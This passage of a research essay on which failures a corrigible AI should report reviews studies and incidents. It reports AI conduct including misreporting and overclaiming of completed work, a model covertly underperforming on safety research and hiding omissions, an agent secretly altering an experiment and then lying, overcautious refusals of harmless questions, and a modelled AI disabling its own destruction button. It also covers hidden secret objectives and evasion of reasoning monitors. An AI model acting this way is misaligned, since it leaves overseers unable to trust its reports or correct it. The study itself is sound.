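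Now suppose the servants bring Alice what she orders when the order doesn't match her values, and ashes when it does. In the first term, the order fails to match two times in three, and she gets a meal worth about 50. It matches by chance one time in three, and she gets ashes, so the average is 0. In the second term, the order always matches, so she always gets ashes and the score is −100. The difference is 100, twice what the obedient servants achieved. But the real Alice's order does match her values, so she gets ashes every time.

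Harms concluded that an AI maximising his measure would become incorrigible and try to ruin the universe by the standards of typical values. He considered deleting the subtracted term. The AI would then have no reason to ruin anything, but when the principal's orders were ambiguous it would do what most simple values favour, which might include gathering power for itself until the ambiguity was resolved. Another repair adds a further layer of random values, but it is more complicated and still subtracts a term. He rejected the formula and kept it only as a warning.

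Even with the faulty term repaired, the measure would be a poor reporting filter and wouldn't help an AI choose between the relief valve and the pigeons. Still, the retraction is a reason for caution about any formula of this kind. Harms had warned from the start that his formula was probably wrong, but none of the researchers who read it seem to have noticed this flaw. He found it himself more than a year later, while working on a toy problem.

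### Penalties for changing too much

In 2020 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli used a collection of goals for a different purpose, to stop an AI from causing side effects. Nayebi describes their method, attainable utility preservation, as counting an action safe only if it leaves a broad set of auxiliary goals essentially unaffected. These needn't be anyone's real goals. Burning down a library makes many goals harder to reach, so an AI can learn not to do it without knowing whether people like books. Like Arbital's proposal to minimise every kind of impact, this method works better for restraining an AI than for choosing what it reports.

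Nayebi's framework for corrigible agents includes a version of this penalty. For k auxiliary goals u₁ to u_k, the penalty is

(1/k) Σ |E[uᵢ if the AI does nothing] − E[uᵢ after it acts]|

The vertical bars mean that improvements count against the AI as much as damage does, so a useful warning can incur a penalty. Suppose one of the auxiliary goals depends on the plant staying intact, and the relief valve is about to fail. If the AI says nothing and the plant explodes, the penalty is zero, because the same thing would have happened if the AI had done nothing. If it warns the manager and she replaces the valve in time, the penalty is positive.

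Nayebi's basic model doesn't cover this case, because the human can only approve an action or switch the AI off. But an AI that applied the same penalty to the effects of its messages would have a reason to keep quiet. The term that protects access to the off switch has the same form, and Nayebi states that it treats raising and lowering the chance of a shutdown the same way. An AI could therefore lose points for reporting a failing switch and getting it repaired. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to report broken safety measures, but this isn't among the five requirements that Nayebi takes from their paper.

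A designer could exempt messages from both penalties. That would remove the AI's reason to stay silent, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to speak. The framework's truthfulness term, which is +1 if everything the AI says is true and −1 otherwise, doesn't provide one either. The AI is allowed to send an empty message, which contains nothing false, so it scores +1 for silence, the same as for truthfully reporting 41 pigeons.

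Nayebi's AI gives deference the highest priority and always waits for permission, regardless of what it and the human each know. So it would never start the plant's overnight production run without asking. But the run's expected payoff would still depend on which solvents the AI distinguished in its messages. The AI's scores for deference and truthfulness would be the same whichever messages it used.

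In Nayebi's framework, the task reward, which has the lowest priority, is the part that can distinguish between these messages. He suggests learning it in the ordinary way, from people's or AI models' ratings of a model's behaviour. An AI built this way would decide what to report using information about values learned from those ratings, even though the parts of its goal that make it corrigible contain hardly any such information.

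This doesn't undermine Nayebi's proof that the AI is corrigible in his model. He also proves that corrigible behaviour can have bad results for the human. To guarantee good results, he assumes that she switches the AI off whenever its plan looks worse than a shutdown, given what she has seen and heard. She could do this every time and still lack the information she needs.

### Raising people's power without inferring their goals

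A separate line of research is about helping people by increasing their control over their surroundings. *AvE* (2020) proposed that an AI could assist someone without any information about their goal, by making it easier for them to reach that goal on their own.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures a person's control, or *empowerment*, by how much their present action reveals about the future:

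I(a; s⁺ | s)

Here a is the action, s is the present state of the world, s⁺ is a future state, and I is mutual information, measured here in bits. If the person's actions make no difference, their empowerment is zero. If they are equally likely to choose any of eight actions, and each leads to a different future, their empowerment is three bits.

The method works well in small worlds. The researchers tested it with simulated people in versions of the cooking game Overcooked, where an assistant passes ingredients and dishes around a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, an assistant trained to increase the cook's empowerment scored about 91, one that acted at random scored 69, and one that tried to infer what the cook wanted scored 39. An AI can therefore help someone without learning their values, and sometimes help more than an AI that tries to learn them.

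The researchers also proved that, over a long enough period, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. Their proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over every state of the world, so the result averages over all conceivable goals. This assumption does little harm in Overcooked because the game's designers included almost nothing that doesn't matter to a cook. It could do more harm at a chemical plant, where nobody has removed the irrelevant variables in advance.

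In these experiments the human and the assistant also see the same state of the world, so the assistant has nothing to report. Suppose instead that the AI knows about two sets of controls that the plant's manager doesn't, and can tell her about only one. The first lets her choose whether a vent releases solvent fumes into the street, which gives her one bit of control. The second lets her set the sign at the gate to any of eight colours, which gives her three bits. If nothing else depended on either choice, an AI maximising her empowerment would tell her about the sign.

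People don't always want more options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that chooses to have a child, which leaves them with far fewer places to go on holiday. An AI that valued the family's options as ends in themselves might try to talk them out of having the child.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, come closer to what people usually mean by power. Potham is also Harms's co-author on CAST. For each goal g that a person might have, the AI estimates C(g), the chance that they would achieve it, with a discount for delay. Their power is then

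log₂ Σ C(g)²

with the sum taken over all the goals on the AI's list. Someone who can bring about any one of eight goals for certain has three bits of power. Squaring C favours reliable control, so two certain options are worth more than four that each work half the time. The full objective also combines the power of different people, with extra weight for those who have least, and looks ahead to their future power.

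Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that an AI could be safe and useful without any beliefs about people's actual goals. But it would still need a list of possible goals, and they suggest deriving one from the generic human goals that large language models have picked up in training. This moves their approach towards the second kind of average. It would require statistical data about people, though none about any particular person, and such data is very close to a general model of human concerns.

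A list like this can still mislead the AI because, as Heitzig and Potham point out, some goals come in many more variations than others, and every variation adds to the sum. Eight colours for the sign would count as eight goals, whereas clean air in the street might count as one. They also describe a version that treats every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the need for a list but again averages over all conceivable goals.

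They expect their AI to give people useful information, but this is an intuition they don't prove. They also say it might mislead people who would cooperate only because they wrongly expected each other to, since encouraging the mistake could increase everyone's power. They suggest an extra penalty to discourage this. In one of their models, the AI usually lets a person pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently reduce what that person could achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also lists manipulating beliefs and sometimes refusing a pause among the possible effects of this kind of objective. An AI that seeks to increase human power may therefore not be corrigible, and it may not keep its principal informed.

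Even an AI that told its principal everything relevant to her own power could leave out what matters to other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated 400 random grid worlds, each with a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They measured how often the bystander ended up with less control than if the assistant had acted at random. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, this happened in between 27% and 56% of worlds, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant didn't move the box because the user never needed to go there. The manager's AI might likewise ignore the smell of solvent, because her own power hardly depends on what her neighbours breathe.

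Assistants that inferred the user's goals still reduced the bystander's control in 49% to 96% of worlds, and those that could freeze the bystander in place did worst. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's control in about half of the worlds where the original assistant had reduced it, but the user did worse. A manager who cares about her neighbours would probably want the AI to protect their control even if she did somewhat worse as a result, but the AI would have to know that she cares about them.

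*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, departs more fundamentally from goal-free measures by defining empowerment in terms of whether a person's situation fits their own values. Suppose a conversation with an AI pressures someone, without their noticing, into thinking that economic needs should override environmental protection. They may have as many options as before, so an AI that only counts options would detect no loss. It would need some idea of what the person valued to recognise the problem. The study also warns that an AI which substitutes its own value judgements for the user's can disempower them, even if it means well. A corrigible AI should therefore know what its principal values but leave the judgement to her.

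### A short list to choose from

Heitzig and Potham also consider an AI with very limited means of communication, the closest case in this research to the plant manager's five messages. The AI labels each of a few buttons with something it could do, and the person presses the one that best serves their goal. The AI doesn't need to predict which button they will press, but it should choose labels so that at least one button is useful whatever the person wants.

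It can do this approximately by sorting goals into groups. It starts with a few goals chosen at random, one for each button, and works out the best plan for each. It then assigns every other goal to whichever plan serves it best, improves each plan to suit its whole group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

The number of options matters too, since a person facing a long list is more likely to choose badly. In a simple version of the model, the best number is e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks the option that serves their goal. For β of about 1.8, the best number is five, and the person would choose correctly about 60% of the time. The AI therefore has a reason to respect the attention limit even if it knows nothing about the person's values, although the formula doesn't determine which five options to offer.

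A list would also help with the three faults at the plant. Suppose the AI can offer the owner two of them and investigate whichever one the owner picks. If it offers the leak and the archive, Ines picks the leak and gains 20, and Karl picks the archive and gains 90. With nine owners like Ines for every one like Karl, the average gain is 27, the same as if the AI knew in advance which kind of owner it had. The AI doesn't need to know the ratio, because the leak and the archive are the best pair for both kinds of owner.

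If the AI offered the two faults with the highest average gains, it would choose the leak and the cost overrun. Both kinds of owner would then pick the leak, and the average gain would stay at 20. The second place on the list is worth more when it goes to a concern that only a minority of owners have. Choosing the list this way improves on averaging, and it suits a corrigible AI because the principal makes the final choice.

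However, the AI has to know that some owners care about old letters before it can put the archive on the list. At a plant with a million readings, it would also need to group them under a few useful headings, such as safety, money and the neighbours. If it grouped all conceivable goals, it would have no reason to choose these headings over pigeons or even-numbered thermometer readings. It can get the headings from a general model of human concerns, but a short list will miss unusual concerns. For example, an owner who breeds racing pigeons on the roof would want to know that the camera had counted 41 pigeons.

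Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course that would help the owner. The AI could start with a broad set of possible goals and adjust their weights as it learned about the people it served. After seeing her feed her pigeons every morning, it could count them among the things she cares about. This would be value learning, but the AI would need it only where its general model was wrong about her.

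## Experiments on models that report their own failures

Nobody has built Cora, but researchers have trained language models to report their own mistakes, failures to follow instructions and secret goals. These experiments are the closest real tests of a filter limited to correction-relevance, because the models have to report only on themselves. To score the reports, the researchers had to decide what counted as a failure, and some of their standards require much more knowledge of people's concerns than others do.

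### Training models to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. In their method, a model answers a request and then receives a message asking for a confession. The model has to list the instructions its answer was supposed to follow, including implied ones, judge whether it followed each, and mention anything it was unsure about. A second model grades the confession for accuracy. This grade doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

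The researchers added confessions to the model's ordinary training and then tested it in unfamiliar situations where models sometimes cheat or make things up. A different grader checked whether the confession mentioned the specific thing the model had done wrong. The model trained to confess did so somewhat better than the one without that training, which was already fairly good at it. In another experiment, a model learned to fool a weak grader about whether each line of its answer had the right number of words. As it learned to do this, it also learned to admit in its confessions that the lines were wrong.

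It isn't clear that the training made the model more honest. The researchers examined confessions that had missed something, from both before and after training, and found that the misses came from confusion or ambiguity, not deliberate omission. The model may have become more thorough, or readier to admit things in general, since on some tests it also confessed slightly more often to things it hadn't done. A principal would welcome the thoroughness, but each false confession would take up some of her attention.

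Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, started with a model that lied. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answers a school-level question, correctly in half of them and wrongly in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model tells the truth.

Li and colleagues tested the model on much longer tasks, in which it also had a secret objective that it was told to keep confidential. In one task, it had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it had to book flights for conference visitors, but only on American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. Afterwards they asked it whether it had a hidden objective. The original model always denied it, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. The F1 score, which penalises both missed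 cases and false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. When there was no hidden objective, the trained model falsely confessed to one at most 1% of the time. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

The training changed only what the model admitted when questioned. The model still completed its secret objectives about as often as before, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether it would report them without being asked, as Cora would. It answered well when asked whether it had been transparent or had complied with its rules, and worst when asked about harm. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training had made the model reluctant to call itself harmful. They also note that some of the objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, weren't obviously harmful. The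 model can find out whether it has a secret objective by looking at its prompt, but to decide whether an overpriced flight is a harm, it needs to know something about the people paying for it.

Li and colleagues also tested the model on questions so hard that it consistently got them wrong. When they trained it to admit errors based on the correct answers, it mostly failed to admit its secret objectives later. Training it to admit errors based on its own mistaken beliefs worked much better. The method seems to teach a model to reveal what it already believes. If the plant's AI doesn't consider a faint smell of solvent a failure, this kind of training gives it no reason to mention the smell.

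### Checking reports against written instructions

Researchers can use a written request as a standard that requires very little information about values. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. None of the models had special training for the test. A program then worked out which files each model had opened, counting a file as opened if the model had seen at least one line found only in that file.

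The models left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because the model either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
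| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Grok-4.6 admitted its gaps less often than Claude Opus 5, but it would have seemed far more honest if Smyth and colleagues had looked only for false claims. They could count its omissions because they knew exactly what a complete report would contain.

Smyth and colleagues' test counts an unopened file as a gap whether it contains a serious defect or nothing of interest. To find out whether the gaps mattered, they planted defects in the files. Models that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as models that had opened every file. But to choose defects worth finding, the researchers had to use their own knowledge of what people want from a review.

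Misleading reports are also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that AI agents had written for software developers. In 37.24% of them, at least one claim contradicted the record of the agent's work or went beyond what the record supported. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database that was missing some tables. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code had discarded every command it was supposed to run. Yang and colleagues also built an automatic detector that agreed well with the human annotators, so a principal might not have to check such claims herself. However, the detector starts from the claims in a report, so if the plant's AI never mentions the relief valve, the detector has no claim about it to check.

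Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In one small example, *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on building other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A plant manager can probably believe a report of failure, but she should be more careful with a report that all is well.

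### Instructions nobody wrote down

Suppose the owner of the chemical plant tells the AI to free up disk space by Friday without interrupting production. The AI overwrites the family's archive of letters and photographs, frees the space by Thursday, and keeps the plant running. If it reports only on whether it followed its written instructions, it has no failure to report.

Confession training requires more than this, because the model also has to consider implied instructions. Karl would surely say he had implied that the AI should keep his family's letters. What Ines implied is less clear, since she would pay only a twentieth as much to keep them. The request is the same in both cases, so the AI can't settle this by rereading it. It needs to know what the owner took for granted, and people usually leave an instruction unstated because they assume anyone would know they cared about it.

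To report on "implied instructions", the AI therefore needs some information about what people value, even though the report was supposed to be only about its own failures. Often it needs very little. For example, almost everyone who asks an agent to run tests also wants it not to invent the results, and a general model of human concerns would cover that.

During training, OpenAI's researchers had the grader score each confession's accuracy. They didn't write down what users care about, so the grader had to judge what a user had implied. The model can learn from those scores which unstated expectations count. This is compatible with CAST, but the model may also learn the grader's mistakes. If the grader treats old letters as clutter, it will give full marks to a confession that leaves them out.

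An AI can also cause harm by doing exactly what its principal asks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a founder was closing his company and owed its investors a final payment. One investor asked why the amount was so low. The founder told his AI agent to draft a short, friendly reply without details, and the agent's draft didn't mention a $35,000 payment to the founder himself. A report on whether the agent had followed his instructions would have included no fault in the reply. A report that also covered the developer's policies might have included one if a policy prohibited helping with fraud, but only because somebody had foreseen that harm and written a rule about it. The smell of solvent behind the plant is within the legal limit and breaks nobody's instructions, so neither kind of report would include it.

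### Not knowing and not telling

If the AI says nothing about the overwritten archive, it may not have realised that anyone would mind, or it may have realised this but not been disposed to tell the owner. Better information about values would help only in the first case, because in the second the problem is that the AI isn't corrigible enough.

Questioning the AI can help distinguish the two. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on 37 programming tasks and wrote thousands of questions about what had happened, including failed attempts, workarounds and remaining risks. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A model that read only their reports to the user could answer 52.0%, while the same model could answer 92.7% when it read the full record. In one task, an agent found that changing a password could cause a server error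 for some users instead of logging them out, but its progress reports didn't convey this.

The agents therefore had most of the missing facts, but many of these were unimportant, and the agents may not have recognised the ones that mattered. Xu and colleagues had two models judge which questions in a sample were relevant to a supervisor. On the 125 that both considered relevant, the reports supported only 55.3% of the answers, compared with 91.4% for the full record. These judgements came from language models rather than people who supervise agents. Still, if models can recognise relevant facts when asked, the agents may have had the necessary knowledge and failed to use it when they wrote their reports.

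Lack of space caused some of the omissions. When Xu and colleagues had the reports rewritten at the same length with the full record available, the share of questions a reader could answer rose by only about eight percentage points. Someone who read everything shown in the agent's terminal, which was almost four times as long as the reports, could answer 73.6% of the questions. Even a supervisor who read all of it would therefore miss a good deal.

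A model can also leave something out because its training has made it hard to say. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers trained a model to keep certain ingredients out of dishes. Training raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing its own constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A version trained with a reward for avoiding the ingredients reported even less, because it had learned to suppress the ingredients' names, which it needed to describe the constraint. Both versions could have left out the constraint without trying to hide it.

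Other cases look much more like unwillingness to report. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, an AI research agent objected to an experiment, secretly altered it, and said that the run had gone normally. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked directly whether the summary had left anything out.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. One experiment used two matched versions of each programming task, one that looked like safety research and one that looked like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially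 no gap.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news article about the same findings, breaks the gap down further. The gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded the runs in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 points after OpenAI excluded runs in which its written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also removed every run in which Astra had expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Astra's doubts are therefore associated with the poor work, but most of the gap came from runs in which it neither refused nor wrote down a decision to withhold help.

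OpenAI found that Astra explicitly planned to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of real safety requests from OpenAI employees, compared with 0.11% of their requests about capabilities. In one case described by IT之家, a researcher asked for a dataset that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. Astra didn't need to learn more about what the researcher cared about to see that the omission mattered, because the researcher had asked for the reasoning.

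OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. A model might reasonably object to some of the work, such as training other models to misbehave, but it could have refused openly, and the researchers would have known to find another way. On one test, a grader used in training also scored concealed poor work above both an open refusal and a complete job, though OpenAI couldn't establish that this had caused the problem. Confession training tries to avoid such incentives by grading the report separately from the work.

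The Astra case gives some support to Harms's worry about training an AI to be both corrigible and ethical. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the model had ethical concerns, applied them too broadly, and let them interfere with what it told its principal. Knowing more about human values might have made its concerns more sensible. But a corrigible AI would have disclosed the omission even if its concerns were mistaken.

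According to OpenAI's safety report on the GPT-6.2 models, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, these models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The models knew about the obstacles, so ignorance of the facts can't explain the omissions, but they may have misjudged which obstacles were worth mentioning.

### When there is no answer key

The researchers could score all these reports by checking them against information they had, such as a secret objective in a prompt or a list of unopened files. People overseeing a more capable AI may have no such information. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried to prepare for this by testing only methods that used no labelled examples from the situations in which the models lied. General training in honesty raised the average rate of honest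 answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

They counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false. This definition requires no judgement about what matters to people, but it doesn't count keeping quiet as lying. Lie detectors have the same limitation, according to later work from Anthropic, where several of these researchers are based. The detectors score only what a model asserts and can miss a great deal that it conceals.

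Li and colleagues warn that their results might not apply to goals a model picks up by accident in training, because it might pursue such a goal without being able to describe it. Under CAST, accidental goals are among the flaws the principal most needs to hear about. With stronger models, it may also be harder to tell whether a model doesn't know about a flaw or is unwilling to report it. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra's motives relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges, mostly from tests in which it told models to try, that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of that reasoning under adversarial conditions. Astra also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

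None of these models had corrigibility as its only goal, so a CAST model might be more forthcoming than any of them. It would still have to decide which of its failures to report first. Li and colleagues gave their model one secret to reveal at a time, and OpenAI's confessions weren't limited to five messages, so neither model had to make that choice. The confession grader even tended to score longer confessions higher, whereas the plant's manager needs a short report from an AI that has made a thousand small mistakes in one morning.

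## Experiments on whether models know what people want to be warned about

A defender of CAST can argue that an AI would use a general model of human concerns to pick the right five mistakes to report out of a thousand. Language models are the obvious place to look for such a model, because they have learned from vast amounts of text in which people complain, warn each other and explain what went wrong.

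An AI with such a model could still fail the plant's manager in three ways. It could fail to notice a risk, for example if it has all the readings but never works out that a relief valve that hasn't moved for a month may be stuck. It could notice the risk but rank it too low, and tell her about something trivial, such as the pigeons, instead. Or it could know that the valve matters more than anything else it has seen and still not mention it, perhaps because she only asked about the electricity bill. Knowledge of human concerns should help most with ranking. Noticing also takes engineering knowledge and a habit of looking for problems, and an AI that isn't disposed to speak up may stay silent however well it understands people.

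### What matters and how much

In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), law professor Yonathan Arbel tested whether language models judge conduct the way ordinary people do. A model trained on law textbooks can reproduce the textbook answer, so he repeated three published experiments in which ordinary people's judgements had departed from the textbooks. Models also tend to tailor their answers to what the experimenter seems to want when they see two versions of a story side by side, so he randomly gave each session only one version. He could treat the sessions as separate experimental subjects because a model keeps no memory between them.

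Across nearly 10,000 simulated judgements, the models reproduced the human patterns. When they judged carelessness, they gave more weight to whether someone had behaved as others do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost, the reverse of what textbooks teach. They rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. They also showed the puzzling human tendency to judge that a lie about an important detail undermines consent less than a lie about what the transaction essentially is, even if the detail matters more to the person deceived.

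This is good evidence that models have absorbed attitudes they couldn't have got from the official rules. However, Arbel also found that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters, because they exaggerate some effects and understate others. A manager who reads five messages a day needs the AI to know how much things matter too, although a rough idea is often enough, as it was with Karl's archive.

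Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, tested ranking more directly by having 13 models summarise the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. They assumed that a model drops the least important information first. The documents were 200 medical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. For each type of document, the researchers listed questions that it usually answers and checked which ones the summaries still answered. Eighteen experts separately rated how important the questions were.

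The models ranked information very consistently, with a correlation of about 0.98 between runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But their correlation with the experts' ratings averaged only 0.24. When the researchers asked the models to rate the questions directly, as the experts had done, the average rose to 0.32, and GPT-4o reached 0.53. The table gives three examples, on a scale from 1 to 5.

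| Information | Importance implied by the models' summaries | Models' rating when asked | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant statistical results of a medical trial | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Main treatment tested in a medical trial | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Wider context of an astrophysics study | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The physicians all gave the statistical results the top rating because they look for these in a trial. The models also rated them as important when asked, but tended to leave them out when space was short. So the models had at least some of the right knowledge but didn't use it when choosing what to include.

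Some of the mismatch comes from the experts, who often disagreed. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics. It averaged about 0.37 across the four types of document, so GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. In a field like astrophysics, there may be hardly any shared ranking for a model to learn. The experts also rated questions in the abstract and might have chosen differently if they had written summaries themselves. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

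The models' stated ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with what they kept in their summaries, which is a more worrying result for a principal. If the plant manager's AI resembled these models, asking it what it considers important would be a poor way for her to find out what it was leaving out of its reports.

### Dangers nobody asked about

*Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task closer to warning someone than summarising a text is. In its test, PaSBench, the user doesn't ask anything. The model receives either a written log of someone's activities or a strip of up to four pictures. It is told only to act as a reminder assistant, and it has to decide whether the person is in danger or soon will be. The 416 scenarios cover everyday risks from home, food, sport, the outdoors and emergencies.

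The researchers tested 36 models and ran each one 16 times per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, identified the danger in 71% of its attempts on pictures and 64% on logs. It was also inconsistent, missing 45% of the dangers in pictures and 55% of those in logs at least once in 16 attempts.

Lack of safety knowledge explains little of this. When Yuan and colleagues turned the safety facts behind the pictures into true-or-false questions, the models got more than 80% right. Yuan and colleagues also took dangers that Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano had missed and asked the models whether anyone in the scenario was breaking the relevant safety rule. The models found the problem in 68% to 93% of cases. GPT-4.1-nano identified only about 30% of the dangers in pictures on a single attempt, but it found 87.5% of them at least once in 32 attempts. The models had instructions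 to look for danger and no apparent reason to hide it, so they mostly seem to have failed to notice it.

Running the plant's AI 32 times wouldn't solve the manager's problem, because somebody would have to sort 32 sets of warnings. Yuan and colleagues suggest having the model propose possible dangers and then verify each one. This should remove many imaginary dangers, but it wouldn't rank the real ones.

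PaSBench doesn't test whether models can rank risks, because people filtered the risks before any model was tested. Each scenario illustrates a single danger from a safety handbook or a government website. The annotators removed risks with minor consequences, such as not checking the expiry date on groceries, and risks that were controversial or very unlikely. An AI at a chemical plant would have to do this filtering itself.

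*When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which the user asks about something other than the danger. One user sends a photograph of a potted plant and asks whether it makes the room look better. The plant sits on an air conditioner, whose vibrations could shake it off onto somebody. Another user sends a photograph of a flooded road and asks the way to a street. The model passes only if it points out the danger and explains it. The 18 models tested averaged 30.65%, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 57.2%. Once again, models that the researchers quizzed in writing knew more than 80% of the safety facts.

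A model that praises the potted plant may not have noticed the air conditioner, or it may have noticed and stuck to the question. Lou and colleagues didn't test which, but another of their experiments provides a clue. On a smaller sample, they added an instruction about safety to the prompt. One model's score rose from 28.5% to 46% and another's from 33% to 41.5%, so those models could detect some of these dangers but had failed to notice or mention them without a reminder. A third model's score fell from 32% to 24.5%. It began to refuse questions, including harmless ones, instead of giving useful warnings.

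An AI could do well on either test by warning about everything. PaSBench has no safe scenarios. Lou and colleagues included harmless questions, but counted an answer as correct if the model helped without refusing, so a needless warning apparently didn't lower its score.

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also measured false alarms. It tested 13 models on 481 videos that led up to an accident and 259 in which nothing dangerous happened. The models watched in short windows and couldn't look ahead. The strictest test required a model's first warning to name the right danger and to come after that danger became visible but at least one second before the accident.

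The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 20.0% of the dangerous videos. It warned before the accident in 93.6% of them, but its first warning came at the right time in only 30.8%, usually because that warning came before any danger was visible. Models that detected more dangers also raised more false alarms. Some models warned more readily than others, but none was good at telling danger from ordinary activity.

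Claude Opus 4.7 warned early enough at least once in 80.2% of the dangerous videos and gave at least one false alarm in 46.7% of the safe ones. Suppose one clip in 100 from the plant's cameras shows a real danger, and the AI has the same rates. Out of 10,000 clips, it would warn about 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4,620 of the safe ones. The manager would have to check almost 60 of these clips, on average, to find one real danger. At five clips a day, this would take her nearly two weeks.

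The same model did much better in homes than on roads. In daily life, its first warning came at the right time in 56.2% of dangerous videos, and it raised false alarms in 22.7% of safe ones. In driving, the figures were 6.2% and 81.9%. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a dangerous scene at home tends to look odd, such as a stranger at the door at 2:30 a.m., whereas the seconds before a crash look like ordinary traffic. If they are right, the models were partly reporting whatever looked unusual, and would miss the stuck relief valve that way.

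In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models monitor AI agents instead of people. They wrote 1,139 records of agents drifting towards harm, and marked in each one the first sign of trouble and the step at which the harm would become irreversible. In one record, an agent learns that some files are tagged as critical, and a few steps later it deletes them without confirmation. The monitoring model had to interrupt between the first sign and the irreversible step, and identify the type of risk.

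GPT-4o did best among 16 models, with 40.74% of its interruptions correct in both respects. It may have had an advantage because it produced the first draft of the answer key, although people who checked the key agreed with 90.4% of it. On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.61% of the records and too late in 0.44%.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the alarming words in the records with neutral ones. The leading closed models still followed what was happening, but the open-weight models mostly lost the ability to warn in time, because they had been reacting to words like "critical" rather than to the risk. If somebody had labelled the folder as critical, the AI at the chemical plant that overwrote the family's archive might have stopped to ask, but Karl wouldn't have thought to label his grandmother's letters.

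Models therefore tend to say too little when a user has asked about something else and too much when their job is to watch for danger. A developer can move a model from one fault to the other with an instruction, but this doesn't make it better at telling which dangers are worth reporting. Stronger models released since these tests may well do better. But none of the four tests measures how well a model chooses between several real dangers when it can report only one, which is the choice the plant's AI would face every day.

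### The same advice for different people

An AI that knows what concerns people in general could still give a particular person the wrong warning. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference it makes to know who is asking. It used 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half invented, in which someone asks for advice about a subject such as health, money or relationships. In one, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Each scenario comes with up to ten facts about the user, including age, income, emotional state and any history of self-harm.

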